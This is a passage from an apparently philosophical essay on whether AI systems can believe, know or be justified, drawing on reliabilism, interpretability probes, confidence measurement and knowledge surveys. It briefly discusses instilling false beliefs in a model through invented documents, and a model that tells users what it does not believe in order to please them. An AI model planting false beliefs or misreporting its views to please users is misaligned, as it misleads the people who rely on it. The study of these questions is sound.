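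The claim about gravity is different. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It seems wrong to say either that the model believes the law or that it believes the law is false. It has two tendencies, and the wording of the task determines which one it follows.

If the baking claim is a belief, storing and retrieving it reliably does not justify it. On Goldman's theory, memory can preserve a justification but can't create one, so whether the belief is justified depends on how it arose. We can describe the process as learning from text, which may produce mostly true beliefs, or as learning from documents invented to instil a falsehood, which hardly ever does. Choosing between these descriptions is the generality problem again. Lyons would classify the process by the algorithm and its parameters,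 and the model learned the false claim in much the same way as it learned everything else. By that standard the belief might be justified, as Alice's was when her trustworthy uncle was wrong about the capital.

In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues varied whether their documents cited well-known institutions, fictional ones or none at all, and this made little difference to how well the model adopted the claims. They note that earlier work found some evidence that models learn to trust sources that look reliable. But if a learner gives an anonymous page the same weight as an expert's report, anyone who writes enough pages can easily mislead it. In this case the invented pages also displaced what the model had learned from real recipes. It therefore seems best to call the baking claim an unjustified belief and to say that the model has no settled belief about gravity.

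Goldman's condition on defeaters helps less than one might expect. Longer reasoning might have defeated the baking claim, but Qwen considered both temperatures and still chose 450°F. A system that is worse at correcting itself therefore has fewer defeaters, which makes it easier for its beliefs to count as justified. A theory of justification should not have this result, and Palermos's requirement that other parts of the system be able to correct a belief avoids it.

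### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Even with a perfect truth probe, the engineer would learn only about the sentences she thought to test. Chalmers proposes a more ambitious goal, *thought logging*, in which a system takes the facts about an AI's computation as input and lists the AI's propositional attitudes over time. ChatAI's log might record a judgement that Rome is the capital of Italy, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.97, followed by the goal of telling Bob. *Reason logging* extends this by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. The engineer could then see whether the judgement about Rome came from the encyclopedia article or from Bob's suggestion.

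He distinguishes this from finding out which concepts are active. An engineer who knows only that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a model can't tell whether it is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if she knew the whole proposition, she still wouldn't know whether the model believes it, wants it to be true, or merely supposes it for the sake of argument. The circuits that researchers have traced in Claude consist largely of features for concepts such as Texas. To evaluate a belief, researchers need to know how such features combine into a proposition and what attitude the model has to it.

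Chalmers reviews the existing methods and finds that none comes close to a full log. Fact editing and truth probes handle one proposition at a time, and a probe needs labelled examples. Methods that extract features without labels find millions, but most of these features represent concepts rather than propositions. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress in 2024 with probes that detect a name, such as Greg, and a country, such as Italy, and then detect whether the network has bound the two together. This lets them read off the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, although only for small, artificial worlds. No established method yet exists for goals or degrees of belief.

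He also considers the objection that an AI system can't have propositional attitudes because it has no mind. He responds by defining *generalized* propositional attitudes, which play a similar role in explaining behaviour but require no mind. Even a thermostat has them, since it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature. Researchers can then study these attitudes without first settling whether AI systems have minds. But a theory of justification would still have to specify which of the attitudes it applies to, as with the Roomba's quasi-beliefs.

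Chalmers rejects the claim that an account of the algorithm would make attitudes unnecessary. Such an account might predict everything ChatAI outputs, often more precisely than attributing attitudes would. But it could be too complicated for anyone to follow, and it might not explain why the model gave its answer. It could also miss what different systems have in common, such as that they all answer "Rome" because they represent it as the capital. This last point bears on Ramsey, Stich and Garon's worry that two networks which store the same fact share no pattern of weights, since the networks may still be alike in what they represent and how they use it.

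### Representation without settled action

In a 2026 paper in *Philosophy of AI*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models meet the conditions that existing theories place on belief. They ask separately whether a model has internal states that represent the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act.

On representation they are confident. They test language models against five conditions from different theories and argue that models satisfy each of them:

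- *The states carry information about the world.* Researchers can read the positions of cities from the activations of Llama 2 with a simple probe.
- *The states cause the output.* Changing the Othello network's representation of the board changes its moves.
- *The states support recognisable reasoning.* A network trained on a type of addition first memorised examples, then developed a general method that worked on new ones.
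- *The states mirror the structure of what they represent.* After seeing a few examples that matched names for shades of red to numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could also match names for shades of blue.
- *The states result from selection.* Training plays the part that evolution plays in Millikan's account of function.

Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the evidence for the third condition is mixed. Some researchers think the Othello network chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. Models have also learned statements of the form "A is B" without being able to use "B is A", a failure similar to that of the edited model that put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A network can represent something and still reason about it poorly. Goldstein and Levinstein also accept that a Roomba may meet some of the conditions to some degree, and claim only that language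 models meet them much better.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models act in the way that having beliefs and desires requires. According to interpretivism, a system must pursue goals in a reasonably consistent way to have beliefs and desires. Software agents based on language models provide some evidence of this, since they divide a programming task into steps, write and test the code, and change the plan when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein list three complications. The user sets the agent's goals, each session normally starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training may have given the agent a mix of tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt.

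The first two complications seem less serious than the third, sensitivity to the prompt. An employee who carries out someone else's instructions has beliefs about how to do so, and a person with severe amnesia can have beliefs that last only an hour. But if a small change in Bob's wording leads ChatAI to name a different capital, we can't explain its answers by saying that it believes Rome is the capital. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs.

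They suggest two possible responses. The first is that each conversation may involve a different agent with its own beliefs, so that disagreement between conversations is like disagreement between people. This would help only if the answers were stable within a conversation. The second is that the model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it does not believe. An engineer could test the second response in ChatAI by checking whether a representation of Rome as the capital persists and keeps influencing other outputs while the model answers Bob with "Milan". If it does, the second response gains support. If the representation changes along with the answer, the model may have no stable belief to conceal.

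How much the engineer's results would settle depends on the theory of belief. According to *representationalism*, to believe that Rome is the capital is to have an internal state that represents this and plays the right part in the system's reasoning and behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think this view will be easier to apply to language models, because researchers can inspect and alter every activation. An interpretationist would look first at whether the model's behaviour as a whole makes sense in terms of beliefs and desires. If it does, then on this view the model has beliefs whatever its circuits are like. The engineer can still use those circuits to explain how a belief arose and whether the process was reliable.

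## Whether "believes" and "knows" are adequate words for AI systems

Bob has already told his friends that ChatAI "knows its capitals", without philosophers first approving of its behaviour or finding the right internal state. Whether "knows" is a good word here depends on what he is using it for.

To be an adequate word for AI systems, "believes" or "knows" should help people predict and explain what a system does, pick out something real in the system or its behaviour, and support epistemic appraisal. Such appraisal includes judging that an answer was unjustified, that a defeater removed its justification, or that the system knew the answer. A word can do one of these jobs and fail at another. A sailor who calls the sea angry may predict the waves well, though the sea feels no anger. The shadow on a sundial is real and useful, but nobody would call the sundial unjustified when its shadow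 misleads people by moonlight.

More experiments may not settle whether "believes" and "knows" are adequate words for AI systems. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the dispute about these systems to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are.

### Taking the words literally

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defended using "believes" literally for machines in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He thought it legitimate to say that a machine believes something when the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He treated usefulness as a separate matter and was willing to ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat, though anyone who understands a thermostat can predict its behavior without doing so. He thought such descriptions were most useful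 for systems whose structure people know only in part, and ChatAI is one of these.

McCarthy's condition is stricter than his thermostat example suggests. If Bob hears that Alice believes Rome is the capital, he can infer that she would fly there to see the parliament and that a stranger's frown would not change her mind. A thermostat's "belief" that the room is too cold supports hardly any inferences of this kind. ChatAI's answer that Rome is the capital supports many more, but perhaps not the inference that it would keep its answer if a stranger disapproved.

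Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a method of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and assuming it will act accordingly. In 1981 he claimed that any system whose behaviour this method predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). He excluded thermometers by requiring that the method explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does.

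Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful to anyone playing against the program, although no line of its code stated such a rule. For Dennett, the pattern in the program's play was real enough to make the remark true. By the same reasoning, if ChatAI's answers and travel advice are consistent with each other, that pattern is real regardless of how its circuits are structured.

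The intentional stance is less useful for appraising beliefs. Someone taking it predicts what a system believes by working out what the system *ought* to believe, so the stance is a poor guide to beliefs held for bad reasons. Carla's reason for believing that Rome is the capital is that the name sounds grand. Someone taking the stance would expect her to believe it because of her uncle's remark and the letter, and would miss what is wrong with her belief.

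Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that at least some AI systems have beliefs according to almost every leading theory of belief. Their strongest example is the *language agent*, a program that combines a language model with files recording its observations, plans and goals. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their replies in its plans.

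An interpretationist would struggle to explain all these conversations without mentioning the party. A representationalist can point to the sentences in the agent's files, which have meanings, affect what it does, and mostly fit the familiar generalizations about belief and desire. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a larger system, so their verdict depends on how they specify the role. The agent's files fit well if the role comes from everyday assumptions about belief, because its designers built them to work that way, but the agent may not qualify as having beliefs if the role comes from the science of human cognition, since its internal organization is so different from ours.

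Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think these beliefs can also be knowledge. An AI system can use very reliable methods, and its beliefs can be *sensitive*, meaning that it would not hold them if they were false, and *safe*, meaning that they could not easily have been false. Someone might object that justification comes from how things consciously seem to the believer, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that this theory faces strong objections and that AI systems may be conscious anyway.

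Their argument works best for what is written in the files. If the agent's file records that the party starts at five, an investigator can read the sentence, see when the software retrieves it, and trace what follows. But when a resident asks the agent for the capital of Italy, the answer comes from the language model's weights. No file states it, so ChatAI's supposed belief about Rome is not as easy to find.

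Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further than anyone else discussed here. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), which criticises them, quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans". Cappelen and Dever take it as plain that when ChatGPT answers a question about the capital of France, it has understood the question. From simple observations like this, and general assumptions about how mental states depend on one another, they argue that anything that understands and answers questions must also have beliefs, desires and the rest. They deny that this presupposes functionalism.

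Much of Cappelen and Dever's case consists of replies to sceptics. Some sceptics infer that a language model is *just* autocomplete because it can be described as autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever point out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player without being just a basketball player. They also consider the objection that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. They answer that nobody has shown this, and that if "everything" leaves out understanding and answering, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

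Another mistake, in their view, is to treat poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. Children invent facts and refuse to defend them, yet nobody doubts that children have thoughts. This argument is right about minds but less helpful about particular beliefs. If a child asked for Italy's capital sometimes says Rome and sometimes Milan, we doubt that she has a belief about it, though not that she has a mind. A pattern of failures can show that a system lacks a particular belief without showing that it has no beliefs at all.

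They also deny that people who say "ChatGPT understands" are speaking loosely. One of their tests is whether speakers take such statements back, as someone who says it is three o'clock usually will when a friend points out that it is two minutes past. Bob might refuse to take back his remark about capitals, but an engineer who says the model "thinks" the file is missing may withdraw the word as soon as a philosopher asks whether she means it. Usage seems to vary too much to settle the matter.

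Cappelen and Dever answer the charge that ChatGPT lacks justification by arguing that it has evidence for its beliefs. That would give it propositional justification, but an engineer would still have to show that its answers are based on the evidence. Cappelen and Dever deny, however, that research on a model's internal mechanisms can help discover its mental states. If they are right, the engineer has to identify a belief from the model's behaviour before she can use its circuits to learn anything about whether that belief is justified.

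### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025), agrees that deep architecture doesn't matter to whether something has beliefs. He compares believing something to being an extravert. Some arrangement of neurons presumably makes a person outgoing, but being an extravert consists in acting and reacting in certain ways, and a creature with a very different brain could be one too. If some of your friends had an unfamiliar architecture but thought, felt and acted like the rest, you would still want one word for belief in all of them.

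His version of this view includes conscious experience among the relevant reactions. Someone who believes that Rome is the capital is disposed to feel surprise on reading otherwise, as well as to say "Rome" when asked. A system that is never conscious could therefore be at best a borderline believer. Since he expects no agreement about machine consciousness any time soon, he proposes the term *belief\**, with an asterisk, for the part of belief that does not require it. A language model has a belief\* that p if

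- it would consistently output p when asked about p,
- it would often output p when p is relevant to another question,
- it would rarely output a denial of p or a claim not to know,
- it would commonly draw obvious consequences of p when they matter to its output, and
- all this would stay fairly stable unless new evidence against p came in.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and changed its answer to cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs and sometimes the reverse. Schwitzgebel concluded that these models probably had no beliefs\* about these things, though he thought models already did much better with common knowledge, such as the capital of France. These are a philosopher's examples rather than measurements, and newer models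 have replaced both systems.

Belief\* is useful for prediction because Schwitzgebel defined it by a system's dispositions to behave in certain ways. It also picks out something real, since a model either has these dispositions or lacks them. It can support appraisal too, but only with an account of what produced the dispositions, because two models could share every disposition about Rome even if only one acquired them from good sources.

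Schwitzgebel says that an ascription of belief\* need only be good enough for the purpose at hand. Suppose ChatAI is consistent about Rome in travel questions but not in history questions. Bob, who is planning a holiday, can say that it has the belief\*, and an examiner can deny it. Whether ChatAI has a belief\* that could be justified would then depend on who is asking. They could avoid this problem by stating the range of questions they have in mind, as an evaluator must when measuring reliability.

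Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk from words like "believes" and "knows" when they talk about robots. A nurse will ask whether a robot "knows" where the pills are, because a robot that does can go straight to the drawer instead of searching. If someone moves the pills, she will say that the robot "thinks" they are still in the old place. He predicts that after enough years of this, it will seem like a quibble to ask whether the robot *really* believes it.

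The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko argued in *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) that people ordinarily take beliefs to be stored inner causes of behaviour. If no such causes exist, he thinks, ascriptions of belief can still be true and useful, but people are wrong about what kind of thing a belief is. Schwitzgebel replies that the ordinary concept contains conflicting strands. People talk about beliefs as stored causes, but they would also credit an alien with beliefs without asking about its insides. He adds that "she did it because she believed it" need not describe a stored cause, since we also say that a glass broke because it was fragile.

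### Refusing the words

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2022, Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model computes which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi lies to the south of Rwanda. He accepted "knows" as a convenient shorthand, but thought it misleads people when applied to systems that talk so fluently. In his view, believing something also involves being able to check it against the world, which a bare model can't do.

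Shanahan avoids the "just autocomplete" fallacy by saying what is missing. But his argument assumes that a system trained to predict words learns only about words. The Othello network is evidence against this, since it learned to represent the board while being trained only to predict moves. Shanahan's point about checking is stronger, though it applies less to a system with a search engine or a camera. He later became somewhat more willing to describe such systems in ordinary terms.

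Krzanowski and Lipińska take a stricter position in *The Epistemological AI Turn* (2026). They argue that language models lack belief, justification and the ability to evaluate truth, so attributing human-like knowledge to them is a *category mistake*. A category mistake is describing something in terms that cannot apply to that kind of thing, such as asking what colour the number seven is. They propose the term *knowledgeS* for the structured text that models produce in response to complex tasks.

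Krzanowski and Lipińska's argument seems to support only a weaker charge: if models lack beliefs, it is false to say that ChatAI knows the capital of Italy, but not necessarily a category mistake. No experiment could reveal the colour of seven, whereas researchers can test whether a model's states are accurate, coherent and involved in producing its answers, and the results make it more or less plausible that the model believes something. To show that attributing beliefs to models is a category mistake, Krzanowski and Lipińska would need to show that no result could count in favour of it.

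KnowledgeS also names outputs, whereas Bob wanted a word for what underlies them. It does not help predict what ChatAI will answer next. It refers to something real, because the text exists, but a piece of text cannot have reasons or face defeaters. An evaluator could call the sentence about Rome true or well supported, but she could not use "knowledgeS" to say that ChatAI had ignored good evidence.

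Šekrst (2024), in *Chinese Chat Room*, is mainly concerned with what people assume when they use these terms. Saying that a model "hallucinates" suggests that it perceives things, and saying that it "knows" something implies, on the traditional account, that it has beliefs. She isn't ready to accept that, but she thinks there are enough parallels to justify borrowing some epistemological terms. She also argues that language models can count as generally reliable sources once developers add ways of catching errors, such as looking facts up.

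Her warning about "hallucination" matters because the word affects how we judge a model's errors. A person who hallucinates a cat seems to see one, and may be blameless for believing it is there. As far as anyone knows, a model that invents a birthday has had no such experience. If it is guessing, "guess" is the better word, and it implies a harsher judgment.

Šekrst's use of reliabilism is harder to reconcile with her caution, because Goldman's theory applies only to beliefs. She cites an evaluation that gave GPT-4 Turbo a factual consistency rate of 97.5 percent, though she warns that such a figure does not match real performance. Even a perfect score would not show whether the answers expressed beliefs.

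### Words that may fail for people too

The critics so far compare machines unfavourably with human believers. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that there may be no human believers either. He treated folk psychology as an empirical theory with its own laws. For example, if someone fears that p, then she wants p to be false. If she believes p, and believes that if p then q, then barring confusion or distraction she believes q. He compared these to the laws of physics, which use numbers to relate quantities such as mass and acceleration, while the laws of folk psychology use propositions to relate attitudes.

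A theory of this kind can turn out to be false, as the theory that the heavens turn daily did. Churchland offered several reasons for suspicion:

1. Folk psychology has little to say about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how anyone catches a ball on the run.
2. It cannot explain learning in general, because infants and animals learn before they have any sentences to believe, and handling beliefs is itself a skill that creatures have to learn.
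3. It has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and its territory has shrunk. People once explained the wind by its anger and the river by its generosity.
4. So it may well be a radically false theory, and a mature neuroscience is more likely to replace it than to confirm it.

The failures in the first step are weaker evidence than they seem, because a theory of why Alice booked a flight to Rome may not be a theory of sleep, just as a good theory of prices need not explain the weather. Churchland himself called people's everyday success in predicting one another remarkable, and that success needs an explanation. The point about learning is stronger, and it applies to language models. Folk psychology would not have led anyone to expect that adjusting billions of numbers to predict text would produce a system that can name capital cities.

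His history also gives a reason for caution about applying mental vocabulary to machines. Over two or three thousand years, people stopped applying it to winds and rivers, and now they are extending it again. They may be right this time, but the fact that they do it so easily is not evidence that they are.

Stephen Stich reached a similar conclusion in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). He described Mrs. T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss, who said that President McKinley had been assassinated but didn't know whether he was dead. Most people hesitate to say that she still believed he was assassinated. Stich argued that we ascribe beliefs by comparing a person with ourselves, and the comparison gives no clear result for people who are very unlike us. He wanted a science of the mind that did without the concept of belief, though he later gave up this eliminativist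 position.

ChatAI is far less like us than Mrs. T was. If Stich is right about how people ascribe beliefs, Bob learns from "ChatAI believes that Rome is the capital" mainly that ChatAI resembles him in some respects. That may be enough to predict its travel advice, but it would be a poor basis for a theory of justification, because how justified a state is should not depend on how much its owner resembles the person judging it.

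An eliminativist can grant that "believes" and "knows" help with prediction, but denies that they refer to real states, and so has to rebuild appraisal from scratch. If nobody has beliefs, nobody has justified beliefs, including about eliminativism. Churchland thought this objection begged the question, since a better theory might replace both "believes" and "is justified". He may be right, but until that theory exists, the eliminativist can't tell the engineer what was wrong with Carla.

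### Whether a model is literally 75 percent confident

Researchers routinely describe models as more or less confident, which makes their usage a good test case. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that most of them mean it literally. Researchers ascribe confidence in claims about films and chemistry as well as in claims about which word comes next, which counts against reading "75 percent confident" as shorthand for the probability of a word. They also say they aim to build honest models, and they carefully distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. This counts against the view that they just want a useful number, whatever its source.

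Statements that attribute credences to models are true or false, and Keeling and Street think they could all be false. Models may have credences, but other explanations of their abilities remain possible. Even if models do have credences, the usual methods may not measure them accurately.

One method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The software chooses each word at random according to its probability, which depends on a setting called the temperature, T:

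probability of word k = e^(x_k/T) ÷ (sum of e^(x_i/T) over all words i),

where x_k is the score that the network gives to word k. Suppose that only "Rome" and "Milan" are in play and that the score for "Rome" is higher by 2. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "Rome" 88 percent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 98 percent of the time, and at 2 only 73 percent. Bob can't change what ChatAI believes by adjusting a setting, so at most one of these figures could be its confidence. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, normally 1, and sampling from all the words. They add that nobody has yet explained why the share of answers should match the model's confidence even then.

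Another method reads the probabilities directly. Since "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all agree with a statement, a researcher might add up the words on each side:

credence = P(words for yes) ÷ [P(words for yes) + P(words for no)].

If the words for "yes" have a total probability of 0.70 and those for "no" have 0.10, the result is 0.875. But the model may also have given 0.12 to "probably". That word also expresses an attitude to the statement, and there is no obvious way to combine its probability with the others. The probabilities also change when the researcher asks "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" instead of "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", and she has no basis for preferring either wording.

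The number a method assigns to an AI system's answer can be useful even if it doesn't measure a mental state. If ChatAI is right on 80 percent of the answers to which the method assigns 0.8, Bob can rely on the method. But to appraise ChatAI itself, we need to know what the number measures. If the number is too high, we can call ChatAI overconfident only if the number measures its confidence; otherwise, the method is at fault.

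### When the answer changes

When an AI system's answers depend on how a question is worded, it is harder to say what the system believes, as well as how confident it is. For example, ChatAI might name Rome when Bob asks for "the capital of Italy" and Milan when he asks for "the city from which Italy is governed". Before we stop using the word "believes" for such a system, we should ask how inconsistent people can be while we still say they believe something.

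In Young's hint experiment, models changed to the suggested wrong answer in about 29 percent of the runs with hints. The prompts differed by a hint rather than a paraphrase, and some hints were real evidence, so not every change was a fault. Still, a model that abandons its answer because a user mentions another one does not seem to hold that answer as a firm belief.

People do something similar. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time, although people who judged alone almost never made the mistake. This rate isn't directly comparable to the models' rate, since comparing lines is easy and many of the models' questions were hard. When Asch interviewed the participants, some had come to doubt what they saw, while others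 had seen the right answer but hadn't wanted to stand out. This suggests that only some of the changed answers reflected changed beliefs.

Wording affects people too. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, 22 percent did. We might well conclude that many of these people had no settled preference between the programmes, but we don't conclude that they had no beliefs. It is also natural to say that ChatGPT has no settled preference about waffles.

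But hardly any adult who speaks Italian would name different capitals in reply to the two questions about Italy. People are most inconsistent when they are guessing, choosing between unfamiliar options or under social pressure. If a model were inconsistent in the same situations, "believes" would describe it about as well as it describes us. If the model were also inconsistent about plain facts that it gets right when the question is worded differently, we could not excuse that by comparing it with people.

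*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines whether failures of this kind refute the claim that language models have minds. It finds that such arguments have force against the boldest claims but leave room for a modest view, which it defends. On this view, everyday practice gives some reason to attribute states such as belief and knowledge to these models, while claims about consciousness need more support. That seems a fair response to inconsistency, as long as people apply it one subject at a time. For example, ChatAI might believe that Rome is the capital of Italy but have no belief about the capital of an obscure province.

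Assigned characters are a separate case. Suppose a developer tells ChatAI to play a proud Milanese who insists that Milan is the real capital of Italy. Its answers change, but anyone who knows the role can explain and predict them. If ChatAI goes back to saying Rome when Bob says he needs to book a real flight, it is well described as "believing the capital is Rome but playing a part".

Now suppose that the developer assigns only a manner, such as that of a cheerful primary-school teacher, and ChatAI starts to answer "Milan". Nothing about cheerful teachers explains this, so it is better to say that ChatAI has no stable belief on the matter than to treat the teacher and the usual assistant as different believers. If they were different believers, every change of tone might create a new one, and the word "believes" would no longer help Bob predict anything. In the case of the Milanese, an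 evaluator should ask about the belief behind the role. In the teacher's case there may be no belief to assess, and the evaluator should criticise the system for being unstable rather than for holding an unjustified belief.

### Five definitions of "knows"

Computer scientists often count a language model as knowing a fact if it completes one sentence correctly, such as "The capital of Germany is". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compared this practice with five definitions adapted from philosophers:

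- *True belief.* The statement is true, and the model believes it, everything that follows from it, and nothing that conflicts with it.
- *Justified true belief.* The statement is true, the model believes it, and the model or its inference is at least partly interpretable, for example because it can give a rationale.
- *Knowledge as basic.* The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank".
- *Intellectual virtue.* The statement is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at truth.
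- *Prediction.* The model probably has true beliefs, in the sense of the first definition, about the statement and the relevant things that follow from it.

Fierro and colleagues tested some of these definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. They concluded that, on the first definition, the model did not know that platypuses are mammals, because its other answers conflicted with this. When asked to explain step by step, it described the features that make platypuses mammals despite some exceptions, so it did know on the second definition. It also met the prediction definition, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is right in most cases.

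The conflict may not be real. A biology teacher who says that mammals don't lay eggs usually means that mammals in general don't, and she can say so while knowing that platypuses do. Finding a contradiction would require asking whether *any* mammals lay eggs. The first definition is also too strict for people. Someone can believe the axioms of arithmetic without believing everything that follows from them, and this definition would then imply that the person doesn't know the axioms.

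The second definition is too easy to meet, since a model can give a rationale that its answer does not depend on. The virtue definition requires the right cause, but this standard is severe, since few people believe anything *only* because they aim at truth. Fierro and colleagues suggest that research on a model's mechanisms could help here by distinguishing recall from guessing.

They also surveyed 105 people, about half of whom called themselves philosophers and 36 percent computer scientists. Respondents rated a short statement of each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" a rating of 1 or 2.

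| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The survey's description of true belief left out the demanding condition about consequences, which may be why philosophers disliked that definition. Its description of the prediction definition included the word "useful", which may also have put people off.

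In the survey, 54 percent of the philosophers said language models don't know anything now, and 11 percent said they do. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34 percent saying they do and 31 percent saying they don't. Larger shares of both groups, 24 percent of philosophers and 55 percent of computer scientists, said such models could know things in theory. Few respondents in either group denied that non-human entities can know things, though that question covered animals too.

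These groups were small (eleven percent of the philosophers is about six people), and the survey predates most of today's systems. It is more useful for showing where the disagreement lies. Both groups favoured definitions of knowledge that require justification or intellectual virtue, so they differed less about what knowledge requires than about whether language models have it. Neither group preferred a standard by which a model "knows" a fact because it completed one sentence.

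### How other people use the words

Šekrst notes that social media users write that ChatGPT "believes" things and that chatbots "tell lies". Researchers have less systematic evidence about what these users mean. In a 2024 study, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States and found that most were willing to allow some possibility that ChatGPT has conscious experience. Frequent users were more willing to do so. People who ascribed more consciousness to ChatGPT also tended to ascribe to it more of the mental states that go with experience.

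The study's questions were about consciousness, and someone can think a machine knows the capital of Italy without thinking it feels anything. Allowing some possibility that AI is conscious is also much weaker than believing that it is. Schwitzgebel, who cites the study, still describes popular opinion as strongly against the idea of conscious AI. So the results don't show whether Bob, when he says that ChatAI "knows its capitals", thinks it has a mind like Alice's or just expects correct answers.

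Philosophers also disagree about how much weight such usage deserves. Cappelen and Dever start theorizing from the observation that ChatGPT understands questions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect assumptions drawn from humans. If so, those judgements can't independently confirm that chatbots have human-like states.

Usage could also settle the matter by changing what the words mean. If most people come to use "believes" for what Schwitzgebel calls belief\*, "ChatAI believes that Rome is the capital" may become literally true without any change in ChatAI. Bob could then learn from the sentence what to expect from ChatAI, and the sentence would describe a real pattern. But "believes" would no longer imply everything it now implies when applied to Alice, and the engineer would have to check whether "justified" had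 changed meaning too.

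## Evaluating AI systems with revised or replacement concepts

An engineer can adopt a deliberately designed concept without waiting for everyday usage to change, and she can find out in advance which faults it lets her describe. Paul Churchland proposed judging a system by how well its internal "maps" fit the world. The philosopher L. A. Paul looks at how reliably a system performs a task. Several computer scientists in the 1980s looked at what a machine's current state rules out.

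### Churchland's maps

Churchland argued in 1981 that there may be no beliefs, so he needed an account of knowledge that did not depend on them. *What Happens to Reliabilism When It Is Liberated from the Propositional Attitudes?* (Churchland 2007) starts from Goldman's theory, which explains knowledge by the reliability of the mechanisms that produce it. Churchland approved of this approach, but he thought neuroscience had shown that most human knowledge, and perhaps all of it, does not consist of propositional attitudes.

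In *Reflections on Neurocomputational Reliabilism*, Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman (2011) explain and criticise Churchland's alternative. If a network has three hidden units, each input produces three activation values, which an investigator can plot as a point in three-dimensional space. Inputs that produce similar activations lie close together. Churchland compared such a space to a map. A road map is accurate when the distances on it match, to scale, the distances between real places. Similarly, a network's space is *representationally successful* when the distances between its points match real similarities between the things they represent.

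Churchland required a mechanism that mostly produces representationally successful activations, in place of Goldman's requirement of a process that mostly produces true beliefs.

Suppose that ChatAI's activations for Rome and Milan lie 4.8 units apart, those for Rome and Naples 1.9, and those for Milan and Naples 6.6. The cities are about 480, 190 and 660 kilometres apart, so the activations form an accurate map at 100 kilometres to the unit. This doesn't show that the model represents Rome as the *capital*. An investigator would have to check other similarities, such as whether the activation for Rome lies closer than the one for Milan to those for Paris and Madrid.

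This account handles some things better than the ordinary concept of belief, since a map can be slightly wrong and can guide a skill that nobody could put into sentences. It also helps with Ramsey, Stich and Garon's worry that two networks can store the same facts without sharing any pattern of weights. Churchland treated the information in a network's weights as its *theory* and held that two networks have the same theory if the distances between their activations match, however much their weights differ.

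The account has more trouble with single answers. One point on a map is neither accurate nor inaccurate by itself, because accuracy depends on its distances from other points. An investigator can still object that ChatAI has put Sydney among the capitals, since that position is wrong relative to other cities. But a map cannot easily show that Rome is not the capital, or that the capital is either Perth or Canberra. ChatAI writes sentences like these all the time, and an evaluator wants to know whether they are true.

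Knowledge can be treated as a skill and still involve propositions. According to Piccinini and Hetherington in *Synthese*, knowing that Rome is Italy's capital means knowing how to represent that fact, ground the representation in the fact, and use it to guide action. If ChatAI answers "Rome" only because Bob suggested it, the answer may be right and may lead to good travel advice, but the model hasn't grounded it in the fact.

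*Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026) recommends Churchland's framework as a starting point for thinking about language models. It also raises the objection that today's networks are not the same technology as those of 1986. His definitions still apply, because anyone can compute distances between a modern model's activations. But such a model has many layers and produces new activations for every token, so an investigator has to decide which of its activation spaces is the map.

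### Networks that classify faces

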